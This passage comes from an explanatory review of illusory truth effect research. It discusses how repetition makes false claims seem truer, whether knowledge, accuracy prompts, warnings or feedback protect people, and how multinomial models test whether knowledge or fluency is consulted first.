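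Participants saw half of the claims for eight seconds each. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, they rated the truth of old and new claims on a six-point scale. The last column of the table shows the repetition effect divided by how much it varied from person to person, so its figures are not directly comparable with the average of 0.37 from Ye and colleagues.

| Experiment and claims | New | Repeated | Repetition effect | Standardised effect (95% interval) |
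|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, scientist | 3.57 | 4.32 | 0.75 | 0.76 (0.41 to 1.14) |
| 1, sceptic | 2.88 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 0.42 (0.15 to 0.70) |
| 2, scientist | 3.70 | 4.56 | 0.86 | 0.78 (0.50 to 1.06) |
| 2, sceptic | 3.18 | 3.78 | 0.60 | 0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |

In both experiments, repetition made sceptical claims seem truer to people who accept climate science. The second experiment also used a survey to group participants by their concern about climate change. Even the 36 people in the most concerned group, the "Alarmed", gave new sceptical claims an average truth rating of 2.97 and repeated ones 3.50.

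Jiang and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment to classify the claims themselves, to check whether they had simply failed to notice that a claim was sceptical. The estimated rating of claims that participants called sceptical rose from 2.46 to 3.14. This result is less secure than the others because the researchers give two 95% intervals for the rise, 0.17 to 1.20 and −0.12 to 1.49, and the second includes zero.

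They conclude that repetition affected both types of claim similarly, because the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.24 and p = 0.60). But the average effect was 0.26 of a point smaller for sceptical claims in each experiment. In the first, the interval for the difference is −0.17 to 0.67, which is compatible with equal effects but also with a much smaller effect on claims that people are inclined to reject. The samples were too small to distinguish these possibilities, especially as each person in the second experiment rated only two repeated and two new sceptical claims.

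A bigger difficulty for the question of expertise is that someone can endorse climate science without knowing much about it. People counted as endorsers if they scored above the midpoint of a seven-point attitude scale. In the second experiment, their average truth rating for new claims that a scientist would make was only 3.70, just above the middle of the rating scale, so they were apparently unsure about many of them. In the first experiment, half of the sceptical claims were true, so rating one of those higher was not a mistake. The study is good evidence that repetition makes a claim more believable even to people who disagree with it, but much weaker evidence about a climatologist who can remember the measurements that refute the claim.

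### How far belief moves

When repetition raises the average rating of a falsehood, some people may now believe it, or everyone may just reject it a little less firmly. Most of the averages in these experiments stayed on the "false" side of the scale. The absurd claims stayed far below the middle. Among the students who knew about the cheetah, the average for known falsehoods also stayed below the midpoint of 3.5. Repeated sceptical climate claims stayed below the midpoint in the first experiment but rose above it in the second, where they were rated slightly higher (3.78) than new claims that scientists would make (3.70). For the claims that participants identified as sceptical, the average after repetition was still below the midpoint.

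True-or-false answers can show how many individual judgments changed, which an average can't. In Brashier's small true-or-false experiment with older adults, participants would have accepted about 26 of every 100 known falsehoods without repetition. Repetition added about four, and they still rejected the other 70. The sample is so small that the four could easily be two or eight. The comparison also shows that repetition should not be assumed to have caused the whole 40 percent error rate on known falsehoods in the experiments by Fazio and colleagues, because many of those errors would have happened on a first reading.

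These experiments are strong evidence that knowledge does not always remove the effect of repetition, but they don't show that knowledge makes no difference. People who know an answer reject falsehoods far more often than people who don't, and on any real rating scale, someone who is nearly certain will usually change their rating less than someone who is undecided.

Even an equal boost on the underlying scale wouldn't prove that people neglect their knowledge. Such a boost is close to what Bayes' rule implies when repetition counts as weak evidence. Someone who used everything she knew, and also gave a little weight to having heard the claim before, would produce much the same pattern that Fazio, Rand and Pennycook simulated.

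The ratings people gave before any repetition are better evidence of neglect. The students in *Competing Cues* rated new falsehoods about 3 on average on a six-point scale, although they could identify the correct answers soon afterwards. If they had been using that knowledge with any confidence, their ratings should have been much closer to 1. Instead, the ratings were near the middle of the scale, where a small increase in belief is easiest to detect. A specialist who is similarly hesitant about a false claim could be nearly as susceptible to its repetition as the students were, despite being able to give the right answer when asked.

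## The view that the first reading matters more than the reader

The students in *Competing Cues* could pick out the right answers when asked, so one remedy would be to ask people whether a claim is true when they first read it. Some psychologists argue that the effect of repetition depends mainly on what people do with a claim at that first reading. In its strongest form, this view implies that it hardly matters who the reader is. People who skim a claim, or think only about whether it is interesting, will tend to find it truer the next time, but repetition should make little difference if they first read it with what researchers call an accuracy focus, meaning that they judge whether it is true.

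### Judging truth first

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, tested this with false versions of well-known facts, such as the claim about the leopard. In their first experiment, 103 online participants read 60 statements, which some rated for interest and the others for truth. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones on a six-point scale. Among those who had first rated interest, falsehoods averaged 2.69 when new and 2.85 when repeated. Among those who had first rated truth, the averages were 2.74 and 2.69, so repetition no longer made falsehoods seem truer.

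Both groups had read beforehand that some of the statements were false, so a warning can't explain the difference. But people who rated each statement's truth also spent longer on it (5.6 seconds versus 4.1), and the task might have made them more suspicious in general. If extra time or suspicion were enough, judging truth first should also protect people from claims they know nothing about. To test this, the next three experiments added obscure falsehoods, such as "The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield" (it was Arthur).

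At the end of the third and fourth experiments, the students (68 and 89, respectively) also took a multiple-choice test that showed which answers each of them knew. In the fourth experiment, the test phase came two days after the exposure phase.

| First task and falsehoods | Exp. 3: new | Exp. 3: repeated | Effect | Exp. 4: new | Exp. 4: repeated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated interest, known | 2.66 | 2.95 | 0.29 | 2.67 | 2.87 | 0.20 |
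| Rated interest, unknown | 3.93 | 4.07 | 0.14 | 3.96 | 4.10 | 0.14 |
| Rated truth, known | 2.44 | 2.32 | −0.12 | 2.61 | 2.52 | −0.09 |
| Rated truth, unknown | 3.87 | 4.02 | 0.15 | 3.91 | 4.08 | 0.17 |

The effect disappeared only when students knew the answer and had a reason to think of it at the first reading. Students who knew the answer but had only rated how interesting the statements were showed the usual effect, and so did students who had judged whether the statements were true without knowing the answer. The three-way interaction that tests this pattern was significant in both experiments (p = 0.006 and p = 0.033).

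This is a problem for the strongest form of the view, because the reader did matter. It also suggests that expertise may protect people when they check a claim as they first read it. A pharmacist who skims a newsletter containing a false claim about a drug may be as susceptible as anyone else when she sees the claim again. If someone had asked her to check the newsletter, her knowledge might have protected her, but the same request would have done little for a reader who knew nothing about the drug.

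The second experiment fits this less neatly. Its 99 students answered "true" or "false", and the researchers estimated their knowledge from norms. Judging truth first removed the effect for well-known facts, but it also reduced the effect for obscure ones, from 12 percentage points to 5. The three-way interaction was not significant (p = 0.133). Brashier and her co-authors plausibly suggest that norms are too rough a measure of knowledge, but the result would also be expected if focusing on accuracy gave some protection without knowledge.

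The results for obscure falsehoods are evidence against a less interesting explanation for all these results, that people simply repeat their earlier ratings. Someone who rates the leopard statement 2 at the first reading might remember this and answer 2 again, which would leave no repetition effect to find. But repeating old answers should also remove the effect for obscure falsehoods, and in the third and fourth experiments the effect for those statements did not shrink at all. The researchers also told participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings, though this is weaker evidence.

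In the second experiment, judging truth during the first reading stopped repetition from increasing students' belief in falsehoods, but it didn't make them better at rejecting new ones. Students accepted 46 percent of the new falsehoods about well-known facts, whichever task they had done first.

### News headlines

In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) tried the same method on real and fabricated news headlines, with 575 participants in two experiments. Participants first rated 16 headlines for interest or truthfulness on a six-point scale. They then rated the accuracy of these and 16 new headlines on a four-point scale. The different scales made it harder for people to copy their earlier answers.

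In the first experiment, which had 172 participants, repetition raised accuracy ratings among people who had first rated the headlines for interest, but not detectably among those who had first rated them for truthfulness. The difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.085). Calvillo and Smelter later realised that they had chosen a sample size suited to detecting the effect within one group, although their hypothesis was about a difference between groups. They therefore recruited 403 people for the second experiment, and the difference was clear (p < 0.001). With true and false headlines combined, the standardised repetition effect was 0.38 after interest ratings and 0.13 after truthfulness ratings. The second figure just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), so repetition may still have had a small effect after truthfulness ratings.

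The second experiment used only political headlines, half favourable to each side. People found headlines that suited their own party more accurate, but this did not detectably affect the repetition effect or how much an accuracy focus reduced it.

Among people who had first rated headlines for interest, belief in fabricated headlines averaged 2.07 when they were new and 2.28 when they were repeated. Among those who had first rated truthfulness, the averages were 2.17 and 2.18. The accuracy focus therefore lowered belief in repeated fabrications by 0.10 but raised belief in new ones by the same amount, leaving the two groups equal when averaged over old and new headlines. The higher ratings for new headlines may be due to chance. Or, if people notice fluency mainly by contrast, new headlines may seem less true when they appear among familiar ones, and an accuracy focus may remove this penalty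 along with the boost from repetition. The experiment provides good evidence that judging truth first shrinks the gap between repeated and new claims, but little evidence that it makes people believe fewer false headlines overall.

### Protection without knowledge

In the experiments by Brashier and her co-authors, an accuracy focus helped only when students knew the answer. Raoul Bell and colleagues found that it also helped when nobody could have known the answer. For *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025), they wrote statements about products from invented brands, such as a claim that the nutrients in "Blofensir's product" reduce tiredness. In one experiment, 527 people read 60 of these statements, did arithmetic for about a minute, and then rated the truth of old and new statements. In the other, 519 people also judged the truth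 of the statements when they first read them. Repetition had a clear effect on the later ratings in the first experiment (p < 0.001) but no detectable effect in the second (p = 0.175).

These were separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to read or to judge. But both experiments drew on the same online panel and used the same materials, so the task is still the most likely reason for the difference. The samples were also large. The researchers calculate that they could have detected an effect accounting for 2 percent of the relevant variation in ratings after judging, whereas repetition accounted for 23 percent after reading.

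Bell and colleagues think people may attach a mental "true" or "false" tag to a claim when they judge it. If they can sometimes recall the tag later, they may rely less on how easily the claim reads. In support of this, participants who had judged statements labelled as advertising to be less true still rated them slightly lower in the test phase. Participants who had only read the statements did not rate those labelled as advertising significantly differently from those from other sources.

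These experiments mainly tested whether heavy advertising changes how people respond to repetition. For some participants, 20 percent of the statements were labeled as advertising and 60 percent as coming from scientific studies. For others, the proportions were reversed. Changing the proportions made no significant difference to the repetition effect in either experiment. Orchinik and colleagues had found that people trust repetition less when most of the headlines they see are false. However, an advertisement is only a biased source, and people may need a clearer signal before they adjust.

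Wording a claim as a question can also reduce the effect for claims that few people know. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, showed some participants statements such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia" and others the same content as questions. In an experiment with 325 people, the repetition effect was much smaller for those who had seen questions, even when they later judged ordinary statements, but it was still significant. These participants had only paid attention to the questions, without answering them.

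An accuracy focus may therefore prompt people to retrieve what they know and also give them a verdict to remember. Remembering a verdict could help both an expert and a novice, but only the expert's verdict is likely to be right. It would not help a novice who had wrongly judged a false claim to be true.

The two kinds of protection might also last for different lengths of time. Bell and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the repetition effect came back after a week, even though participants had judged truth at the first reading. Ye and colleagues write that the benefit fades after about two days, but one of the two papers they cite is by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, whose students still resisted known falsehoods after two days. These findings are compatible if people who know the answer can work out their verdict again, while people who guessed have to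 remember theirs. Nobody has shown this directly, and Brashier and her colleagues did not test a delay longer than two days.

### The first task across many studies

The largest body of evidence on the first reading comes from the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, who grouped 364 of their effect sizes by what participants did in the exposure phase:

| Task in the exposure phase | Effect sizes | g (95% interval) |
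|---|---|---|
| Judging truth | 78 | 0.10 (−0.03 to 0.23) |
| An unrelated task, such as rating interest | 213 | 0.42 (0.34 to 0.50) |
| Passive reading or listening | 73 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.60) |

When participants judged truth during the first reading, the average illusory truth effect was so small that it could be zero. The effect was 0.32 larger when they did an unrelated task instead, a difference nearly as large as the average effect in the whole literature. Most researchers choose claims that few participants know to be true or false, so this is further evidence that focusing on accuracy can help people who lack the relevant knowledge.

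These comparisons are weaker than an experiment that randomly assigns people to tasks, because studies that use different tasks may also differ in their materials, participants and delays. For example, if researchers who ask for truth judgments first also tend to use headlines, which produce smaller effects, the effect would look smaller in their studies even if the task did nothing. Ye and colleagues adjusted for the features they had coded, and the gap between judging truth and doing an unrelated task was still 0.32. But they could not adjust for what participants knew, and they had too few studies of each kind to test whether an accuracy focus helps knowledgeable people more.

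The size of the gap also varies between reviews. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) reports that the earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found an effect of 0.45 after truth judgments and 0.62 after other tasks or none. That gap is 0.17, about half as large. Since the randomised experiments point the same way, it is reasonably safe to conclude that judging truth first reduces the effect, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

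Spending longer on a claim does not by itself seem to protect people from the effect. Ye and colleagues found a larger effect when participants saw each statement for more than five seconds at exposure (0.48) than when they saw it for less time (0.39) or set their own pace (0.34), though these differences became uncertain when the researchers changed their assumptions about missing data.

### Warnings

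Warning people that some claims will be false is less demanding than asking them to judge every claim, but Ye and colleagues found that warnings made no reliable difference. The effect was 0.34 with a warning before the exposure phase and 0.44 without one, but this difference was not significant after they adjusted for other features. Warnings before the test phase made even less difference (0.38 compared with 0.37).

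Jalbert and colleagues assigned people to warnings at random and reached a different conclusion. In their first experiment, 220 students read 36 obscure trivia claims. About half of the students first read a warning that half of the claims were true and half were false. Three to six days later, everyone rated these claims and 36 new ones. The next two experiments, with 282 and 404 online participants, used a 20-minute delay and also tested warnings given just before the ratings. The table gives the percentage of claims that people placed on the "true" half of the scale.

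| Experiment and warning | New | Repeated | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, none | 51.2 | 70.1 | 18.9 |
| 1, before exposure | 51.3 | 60.2 | 8.9 |
| 2, none | 47.9 | 78.5 | 30.6 |
| 2, before test only | 45.9 | 80.4 | 34.5 |
| 2, before exposure and test | 52.9 | 65.1 | 12.2 |
| 3, before test only | 48.9 | 75.9 | 27.0 |
| 3, before exposure and test | 50.3 | 61.0 | 10.7 |

Jalbert and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning before the first reading cut the effect by more than half, and in their first experiment it still reduced the effect days later. The same warning given just before the ratings did not reduce it. They also compared a warning that "half" of the claims were false with one that "some" were, and found no difference.

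A late warning may need to be much more detailed to work. In experiments by Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), which Jalbert and colleagues describe, a general warning before the test phase did not help, but a detailed explanation of the illusory truth effect, with instructions on how to resist it, reduced the effect. Mattavelli and colleagues call this evidence modest and point out that the effect remained significant.

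The null result from Ye and colleagues is weak evidence that warnings given before the first reading don't work. For 162 of their 366 effect sizes, they could not establish whether participants had been warned, so they filled the gaps statistically. They also suggest that a warning may add little when participants are already judging whether statements are true, which would hide its effect in pooled data. The randomised experiments don't have these problems, so they are better evidence of what a warning can do.

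But Jalbert's participants only had to read. In the first experiment by Brashier and her co-authors, people who were warned and then rated the claims for interest still showed a repetition effect, even for well-known facts. A warning may make readers sceptical only if they have no other task.

Warnings also didn't consistently make people better at telling true claims from false ones. In Jalbert and colleagues' experiments, warned participants became more doubtful about repeated claims of both kinds. This is unsurprising with obscure trivia, since a sceptical reader who doesn't know the answer can only doubt everything. An expert could in principle respond to the same warning by doubting only the false claims, but these experiments did not test that.

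### Being told that a claim is false

Telling people that a particular claim is false reduces the illusory truth effect much more than warning them that some claims are false. When participants received claim-specific cues in the exposure phase, Ye and colleagues found an average effect of −0.18 (−0.33 to −0.03), meaning that people on average rated repeated claims as less true than new ones. The average effect was 0.43 when participants received no cue.

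The average combines very different cues. The largest reversal came from delayed feedback, in which participants learned at the end of the exposure phase which claims had been false (−1.12, from seven effect sizes). Immediate feedback gave −0.91, but from only two effect sizes. Cues about an unreliable source, such as a rule that everything one speaker says is false, gave −0.73, and phrases such as "it is unlikely that" gave −0.57. Labels attached to the claims, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute them, had no reliable effect (0.04, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.38), but five effect sizes are too few to conclude that labels never work.

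Participants who showed these reversals may still have been susceptible to fluency. Feedback gives people new item knowledge, and someone who remembers learning that a claim is false has good reason to rate it below a new claim that might be true. An expert who recognises a falsehood at the first reading gives herself similar feedback if she stops to think about it. When she doesn't know the answer, she could look it up. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, raised the question of whether checking obscure claims against reference books or the internet would protect people. The results for feedback suggest that it would, as long as they remember what they found.

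### Who would think to check

In nearly all of these experiments, the experimenter supplied the prompt to judge truth, the warning or the feedback. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to decide for themselves whether a claim needs checking. They can't check everything, and most of what they read is true, so it makes sense to save the effort for claims that matter. A job can also supply the prompt. Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* that focusing on accuracy protects people whose job is to judge online content.

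People may not realise that they need such a prompt. Mattavelli and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which people tended to underestimate how much repetition affected their own truth judgments. Someone who thinks repetition barely affects her has little reason to judge a claim when she first reads it. Expertise could make people less likely to do so if it gives them more confidence in their judgment, or more likely if it makes them check claims in their field out of habit.

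## Do people consult knowledge before or after familiarity?

When a pharmacist rereads a false claim about a drug, she may judge it by recalling the right answer or by how familiar the claim feels. If she checks her memory first, repetition can sway her only when she fails to recall the answer. If she relies on familiarity first, she may accept the claim without consulting what she knows, and learning more pharmacology would do little to prevent that.

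Experimenters can't directly observe whether people consult knowledge first. They only have participants' answers of "true" or "false", and a participant who correctly answers "false" may have known the answer or guessed it. Unkelbach and Stahl had used a multinomial model to separate such possibilities. Fazio and colleagues used the same kind of model in the second experiment of *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* to test whether people consult knowledge or fluency first.

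### Working backwards from answers

A multinomial processing tree shows the mental steps that could lead to an answer as branches, with a probability at each fork. In *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, Gronau, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) describe how to predict the probability of each answer by multiplying the probabilities along each branch, then adding the results for branches that end in the same answer.

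In the simplest tree for truth judgments, a person retrieves the correct answer with probability K and otherwise guesses "true" with probability G. The person therefore calls a true claim "true" with probability K + (1 − K)G, and a false claim "true" with probability (1 − K)G. Suppose participants call 80 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones "true". Subtracting the second figure from the first gives K = 0.5, so G is 0.6. We can infer that these participants knew half of the answers and tended to guess "true" when they didn't know.

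This example doesn't test whether the tree is right, because it has two percentages and two unknowns. A test needs more percentages than unknowns. Researchers then choose the values for the unknowns that bring the predictions closest to the answers, and measure the remaining mismatch with a statistic called G². A value near zero means a close fit. How large G² can get by chance depends on the degrees of freedom, which are the number of separate percentages minus the number of unknowns. With one degree of freedom, a correct model would produce a G² above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. With ten, the cut-off is 18.3.

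### The two models

Fazio and colleagues added a third step, relying on fluency, which happens with probability F and always leads to the answer "true". They put it in two different places.

In the knowledge-first model, a person who reads a false claim first searches her memory. With probability K she finds the answer and says "false", regardless of fluency. If the search fails, she relies on fluency with probability F and says "true"; otherwise she guesses.

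In the fluency-first model, she begins by relying on fluency with probability F, and says "true" whatever she knows. Only if she doesn't rely on it does she search her memory, and only if that search fails does she guess. The probability that she wrongly accepts the false claim is therefore

$$P_{\text{knowledge-first}} = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)G]$$

$$P_{\text{fluency-first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)G$$

In both models, repetition raises F. Suppose G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.28. The table shows how often people would accept false claims, depending on how often they can retrieve the answer.

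| K | Knowledge-first: new | Repeated | Rise in points | Fluency-first: new | Repeated | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 64.0% | 9.0 | 55.0% | 64.0% | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 32.0% | 4.5 | 32.5% | 46.0% | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.5% | 6.4% | 0.9 | 14.5% | 31.6% | 17.1 |

Whether people consult knowledge or familiarity first makes no difference when they know nothing about the claims. When they can retrieve 90 percent of the answers, the knowledge-first model predicts a rise of about 1 point, and the fluency-first model predicts a rise of about 17.

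Oddly, the fluency-first model implies that knowledge makes the repetition effect larger. In the model, someone who relies on fluency calls a repeated falsehood true, which changes her answer only if she would otherwise have said "false". Someone who knows the answer would nearly always have said "false", while someone who knows nothing would have said it half the time. The knowledgeable person would still accept far fewer repeated falsehoods (31.6 percent compared with 64 percent).

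The two models make the same predictions about true claims, so evidence about which step comes first has to come from known falsehoods. A person calls a true claim "false" only if she fails to retrieve the answer, doesn't rely on fluency, and then guesses "false". Both models give this a probability of (1 − K)(1 − F)(1 − G), because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. With K at 0.9, both predict that acceptance of true claims will rise from 95.5 to 96.4 percent.

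### The 2015 result

In the second experiment by Fazio and colleagues, participants judged 176 statements, half of them true. Half were well known and half obscure, according to the norms, and participants had seen half in the exposure phase. There were 22 statements for each of the eight combinations. The fluency-first model fitted the answers well, but the knowledge-first model did not.

Gronau and colleagues later reanalysed the data from 39 participants. The data were more than 10⁴² times as probable under the fluency-first model as under the competing model, a ratio known as the Bayes factor.

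That doesn't settle the matter, because a Bayes factor compares only the models that researchers put into it. The knowledge-first model combined the idea that knowledge takes priority with other assumptions, any of which could have caused the poor fit. Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer examined those assumptions in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (December 2025) and found two problems.

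The first problem was that the data couldn't determine F and G separately in the knowledge-first model, because once memory has failed, relying on fluency and guessing "true" produce the same answer. In the illustration above, people without knowledge answered "true" to 55 percent of new claims and 64 percent of repeated ones. Setting G to 0.4, and F to 0.25 for new claims and 0.4 for repeated ones, gives the same percentages. The estimates of F are therefore meaningless, although this alone doesn't make the model fit badly. Shechter and Klauer solved the problem by estimating one baseline for new claims and then how much repetition adds to it.

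Their second objection, which matters more for the fit, is to Fazio and colleagues' assumption that people retrieve the answer equally often for true and false statements. The Minotaur example suggests that retrieving the answer is harder when the statement is false.

Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, explain how this assumption affects the difference between the percentage of true statements that people call "true" and the percentage of false statements that they call "true". In the original knowledge-first model, this difference is always K, so repetition cannot change it. In the fluency-first model, it is (1 − F)K, which shrinks when repetition raises F. The original knowledge-first model therefore could not explain a finding that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones.

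However, the difference can shrink even when people consult knowledge first, if they retrieve fewer answers for false statements than for true ones. Suppose they retrieve the answer for 70 percent of true statements and 30 percent of false ones, and when they retrieve no answer, repetition raises their chance of saying "true" from 50 to 60 percent. Acceptance then rises from 85 to 88 percent for true statements and from 35 to 42 percent for false ones. The difference falls from 50 to 46 points because repetition sways people only when they retrieve no answer, which happens more often with false statements.

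When Schmidt and Heck refitted the 2015 data with separate knowledge values, the knowledge-first model fitted well (G² = 1.06 with two degrees of freedom). In that model, people had retrieved the answer for an estimated 68 percent of the well-known true statements but only 26 percent of the well-known false ones (95% interval 5 to 48 percent). On this interpretation, participants had mostly failed to recall the answer when they read the falsehood, rather than overriding what they knew, even if they could have picked the answer from a list.

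Shechter and Klauer reached a similar conclusion from seven existing data sets, including the one from 2015. Their revised knowledge-first model and the fluency-first model did about equally well overall. The fluency-first model did clearly better in the study of children and adults, while the knowledge-first model did clearly better in the experiment with 80 statements spanning the range of plausibility.

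### Implausible claims and helpful hints

Shechter and Klauer couldn't decide between the models using the existing data, so they ran two new experiments with 324 participants in total. For the first, they took true statements and plausible falsehoods from earlier studies and wrote implausible alternatives. Another 96 people rated how plausible the statements were. Shechter and Klauer then chose 120 sets, each with a true statement, a plausible falsehood and an implausible falsehood on the same topic, worded as similarly as possible. The 198 online participants rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 statements as true or false. Nobody saw more than one statement from a set.

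| Kind of statement | Standardised repetition effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| True | 0.37 (0.22 to 0.51) |
| Plausible falsehood | 0.25 (0.10 to 0.39) |
| Implausible falsehood | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.31) |

The effect was smallest for the falsehoods that people could most easily reject, whereas the fluency-first model predicts the largest effect there. The three effects differed significantly (p = 0.022), but the intervals for the two kinds of falsehood overlap a great deal. Repetition still increased acceptance of the implausible falsehoods (p = 0.021). A knowledge-first model can allow for this if people occasionally fail to retrieve even an obvious answer.

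The difference in fit was clearer. The revised knowledge-first model had a G² of 0.49 with one degree of freedom, and the fluency-first model had 30.0 with two. Absurd sentences may be awkward to read, and repetition may do less to make them fluent, so Shechter and Klauer also tried a version of the fluency-first model in which the implausible statements had their own starting fluency and their own boost from repetition. It still fitted poorly (G² of 12.9 with one degree of freedom).

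The second experiment, with 126 students at the University of Freiburg, used hints to make answers easier to recall. Before judging "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", a student might read that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Other students read an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the inventor of the steam engine. The helpful hints made students much better at telling true statements from false ones.

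If people consult knowledge first, easier recall should also have reduced the repetition effect, but Shechter and Klauer found no significant reduction. The knowledge-first model still fitted better than the fluency-first model (G² = 13.1 with two degrees of freedom, compared with 47.1 with three), though its own fit was poor (p = 0.001).

Shechter and Klauer explain the result by noting that repetition raised acceptance more for true statements than for false ones (0.50 compared with 0.14). Both models imply the opposite, the fluency-first model more strongly. This result supports the knowledge-first model much less than the first experiment does, because the model did better here mainly by being less wrong about a pattern that neither model can explain.

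### Three experiments with the opposite result

In January 2026, a month after Shechter and Klauer's article, Schmidt and Heck published three experiments on the same two models. They treated half of their 96 trivia statements as known because people in an earlier study had judged those statements correctly 89 percent of the time. People in that study had judged the other half at about chance level. Participants rated how interesting 36 statements were, did a puzzle, and then judged 72 statements as true or false.

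Schmidt and Heck also told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false. This should change how people guess without changing what they know, so each model must fit more results with the same values of K. The first experiment had 170 participants. The second had 208, who received a small payment for correct answers and regular feedback on their accuracy. In the third, 240 people could earn bonuses of up to one and a half times their basic fee.

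| Experiment | Original knowledge-first, G² (10 df) | Revised knowledge-first, G² (8 df) | Fluency-first, G² (10 df) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 (p = 0.278) | 7.9 (p = 0.443) | 9.2 (p = 0.517) |
| 2 | 25.3 (p = 0.005) | 18.9 (p = 0.016) | 14.8 (p = 0.138) |
| 3 | 41.3 (p < 0.001) | 16.8 (p = 0.032) | 11.3 (p = 0.334) |

The original knowledge-first model failed to fit the data in the second and third experiments, as it had in 2015. Schmidt and Heck did not reject the revised model, but only because they had decided in advance to use a 1 percent significance level. At the usual 5 percent level, they would have rejected it twice. The fluency-first model fitted well every time, with fewer adjustable values than the revised knowledge-first model.

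These figures come from pooling everyone's answers, which can mislead if people differ. When Schmidt and Heck fitted models that allowed for differences between participants, the revised knowledge-first model did best in the first two experiments and the fluency-first model did best in the third. They cautiously favor the fluency-first model but don't rule out the other.

The answers themselves show why neither model wins easily. Schmidt and Heck give the percentages for six groups of participants (two in each experiment), and a simple average across the groups gives the following rises:

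| Kind of statement | Average rise in "true" answers, in points |
|---|---|
| Known, true | 4.4 |
| Known, false | 9.5 |
| Unknown, true | 8.5 |
| Unknown, false | 9.4 |

Repetition raised acceptance of known and unknown falsehoods by about the same amount. Knowledge therefore gave no visible protection against repetition, but it also didn't make the effect larger, although the fluency-first model implies it should.

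With Schmidt and Heck's fitted values in the two equations, the revised knowledge-first model predicts that repetition produces an average rise of 6.0 points for known falsehoods, and the fluency-first model predicts 11.7. The actual average was 9.5, which is closer to the fluency-first prediction. In each of the six groups, the actual rise was larger than the knowledge-first model predicts and smaller than the fluency-first model predicts.

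### Why neither order may be right

A result could fall between the two predictions if some people consult knowledge first and others fluency first. Schmidt and Heck raise this possibility and point to the older adults studied by Brashier and her colleagues, who seemed to resist known falsehoods better than students did. They suggest fitting a model that sorts people into two groups, but haven't yet done so. The same person might also vary from claim to claim, checking her memory when a sentence looks odd and trusting the feeling of ease when it doesn't.

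Both models also treat knowledge as all or nothing, so that a person who retrieves anything always gives the right answer. Much real knowledge is less definite, such as a vague sense that a figure is too high. In signal detection theory, which Schmidt and Heck discuss as an alternative, a person has a continuous sense of how true a claim seems and answers "true" if it passes some threshold. This lets her combine weak knowledge with a feeling of familiarity. In *Modeling the Link between the Plausibility of Statements and the Illusory Truth*, Aktepe and Heck instead develop a Bayesian model of how plausibility and repetition interact. They did so because earlier studies disagreed about highly implausible statements and no formal theory explained the interaction.

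A fluency-first model with a fixed F is especially implausible for claims that almost everyone knows are false. Even if people could always retrieve the answer (K = 1), they would still accept a repeated falsehood with probability F, or 28 percent of the time in the illustration. Yet hardly anyone accepts that the earth is a perfect square. People must rely on fluency less often for some claims than for others, and the model doesn't explain how they decide when to rely on it.

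It isn't clear that F measures fluency. In Schmidt and Heck's second experiment, the fluency-first model's estimate of F for repeated statements was 0.05 among people who believed that 30 percent of the statements were true, and 0.22 among those who believed that 70 percent were. In the third experiment, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.26. Participants learned these percentages only after the exposure phase, so it is hard to see how they could have made the repeated sentences so much easier to read. A more natural explanation is that people notice which statements are familiar and trust familiarity more when they expect most statements to be true. That would fit Orchinik and colleagues' finding that people give repetition less weight when most of what they see is false.

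In these models, "first" means that one step overrides the other, which needn't imply that it happens earlier. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, expected people in a hurry to rely more on fluency, because retrieving knowledge seems to be slower. In three experiments, however, time pressure did not increase the effect of repetition. This counts against the idea that familiarity gives an immediate answer and knowledge corrects it if there is time, but it doesn't show which one prevails when both are available.

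### Whether absurd claims can stand in for expert knowledge

The best evidence for the knowledge-first model comes from implausible statements, which people rarely have to judge in real life. Shechter and Klauer reply that scientists often need unusual conditions to tell two theories apart, and compare their experiment with the Large Hadron Collider. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of the models, but a less convincing reason to expect experts to resist falsehoods in their own field.

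People can reject an absurd statement, such as that the earth is square, without remembering any particular fact, whereas a specialist may have to remember a particular trial to reject a false claim. Shechter and Klauer raise the concern that absurd statements may also lead participants to guess what the researchers expect of them. They think this is less likely to have affected their second experiment, which used hints instead, but the hints helped participants remember things that an expert would have to recall unaided.

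Even if knowledge comes first, the protection it gives depends on how often an expert retrieves the answer while reading the claim. In the knowledge-first model, the repetition effect on falsehoods is proportional to 1 − K, where K is the probability of retrieving the answer. With the estimate of 26 percent from the 2015 data, people would keep about three-quarters of the effect they would show without any knowledge. Schmidt and Heck's three experiments give estimates between 43 and 50 percent for known falsehoods, which would leave at least half of the effect. An expert would need to retrieve the answer 90 percent of the time to reduce the effect to a tenth. Someone who has used a fact for years might well do that, but neither pair of researchers studied specialists.

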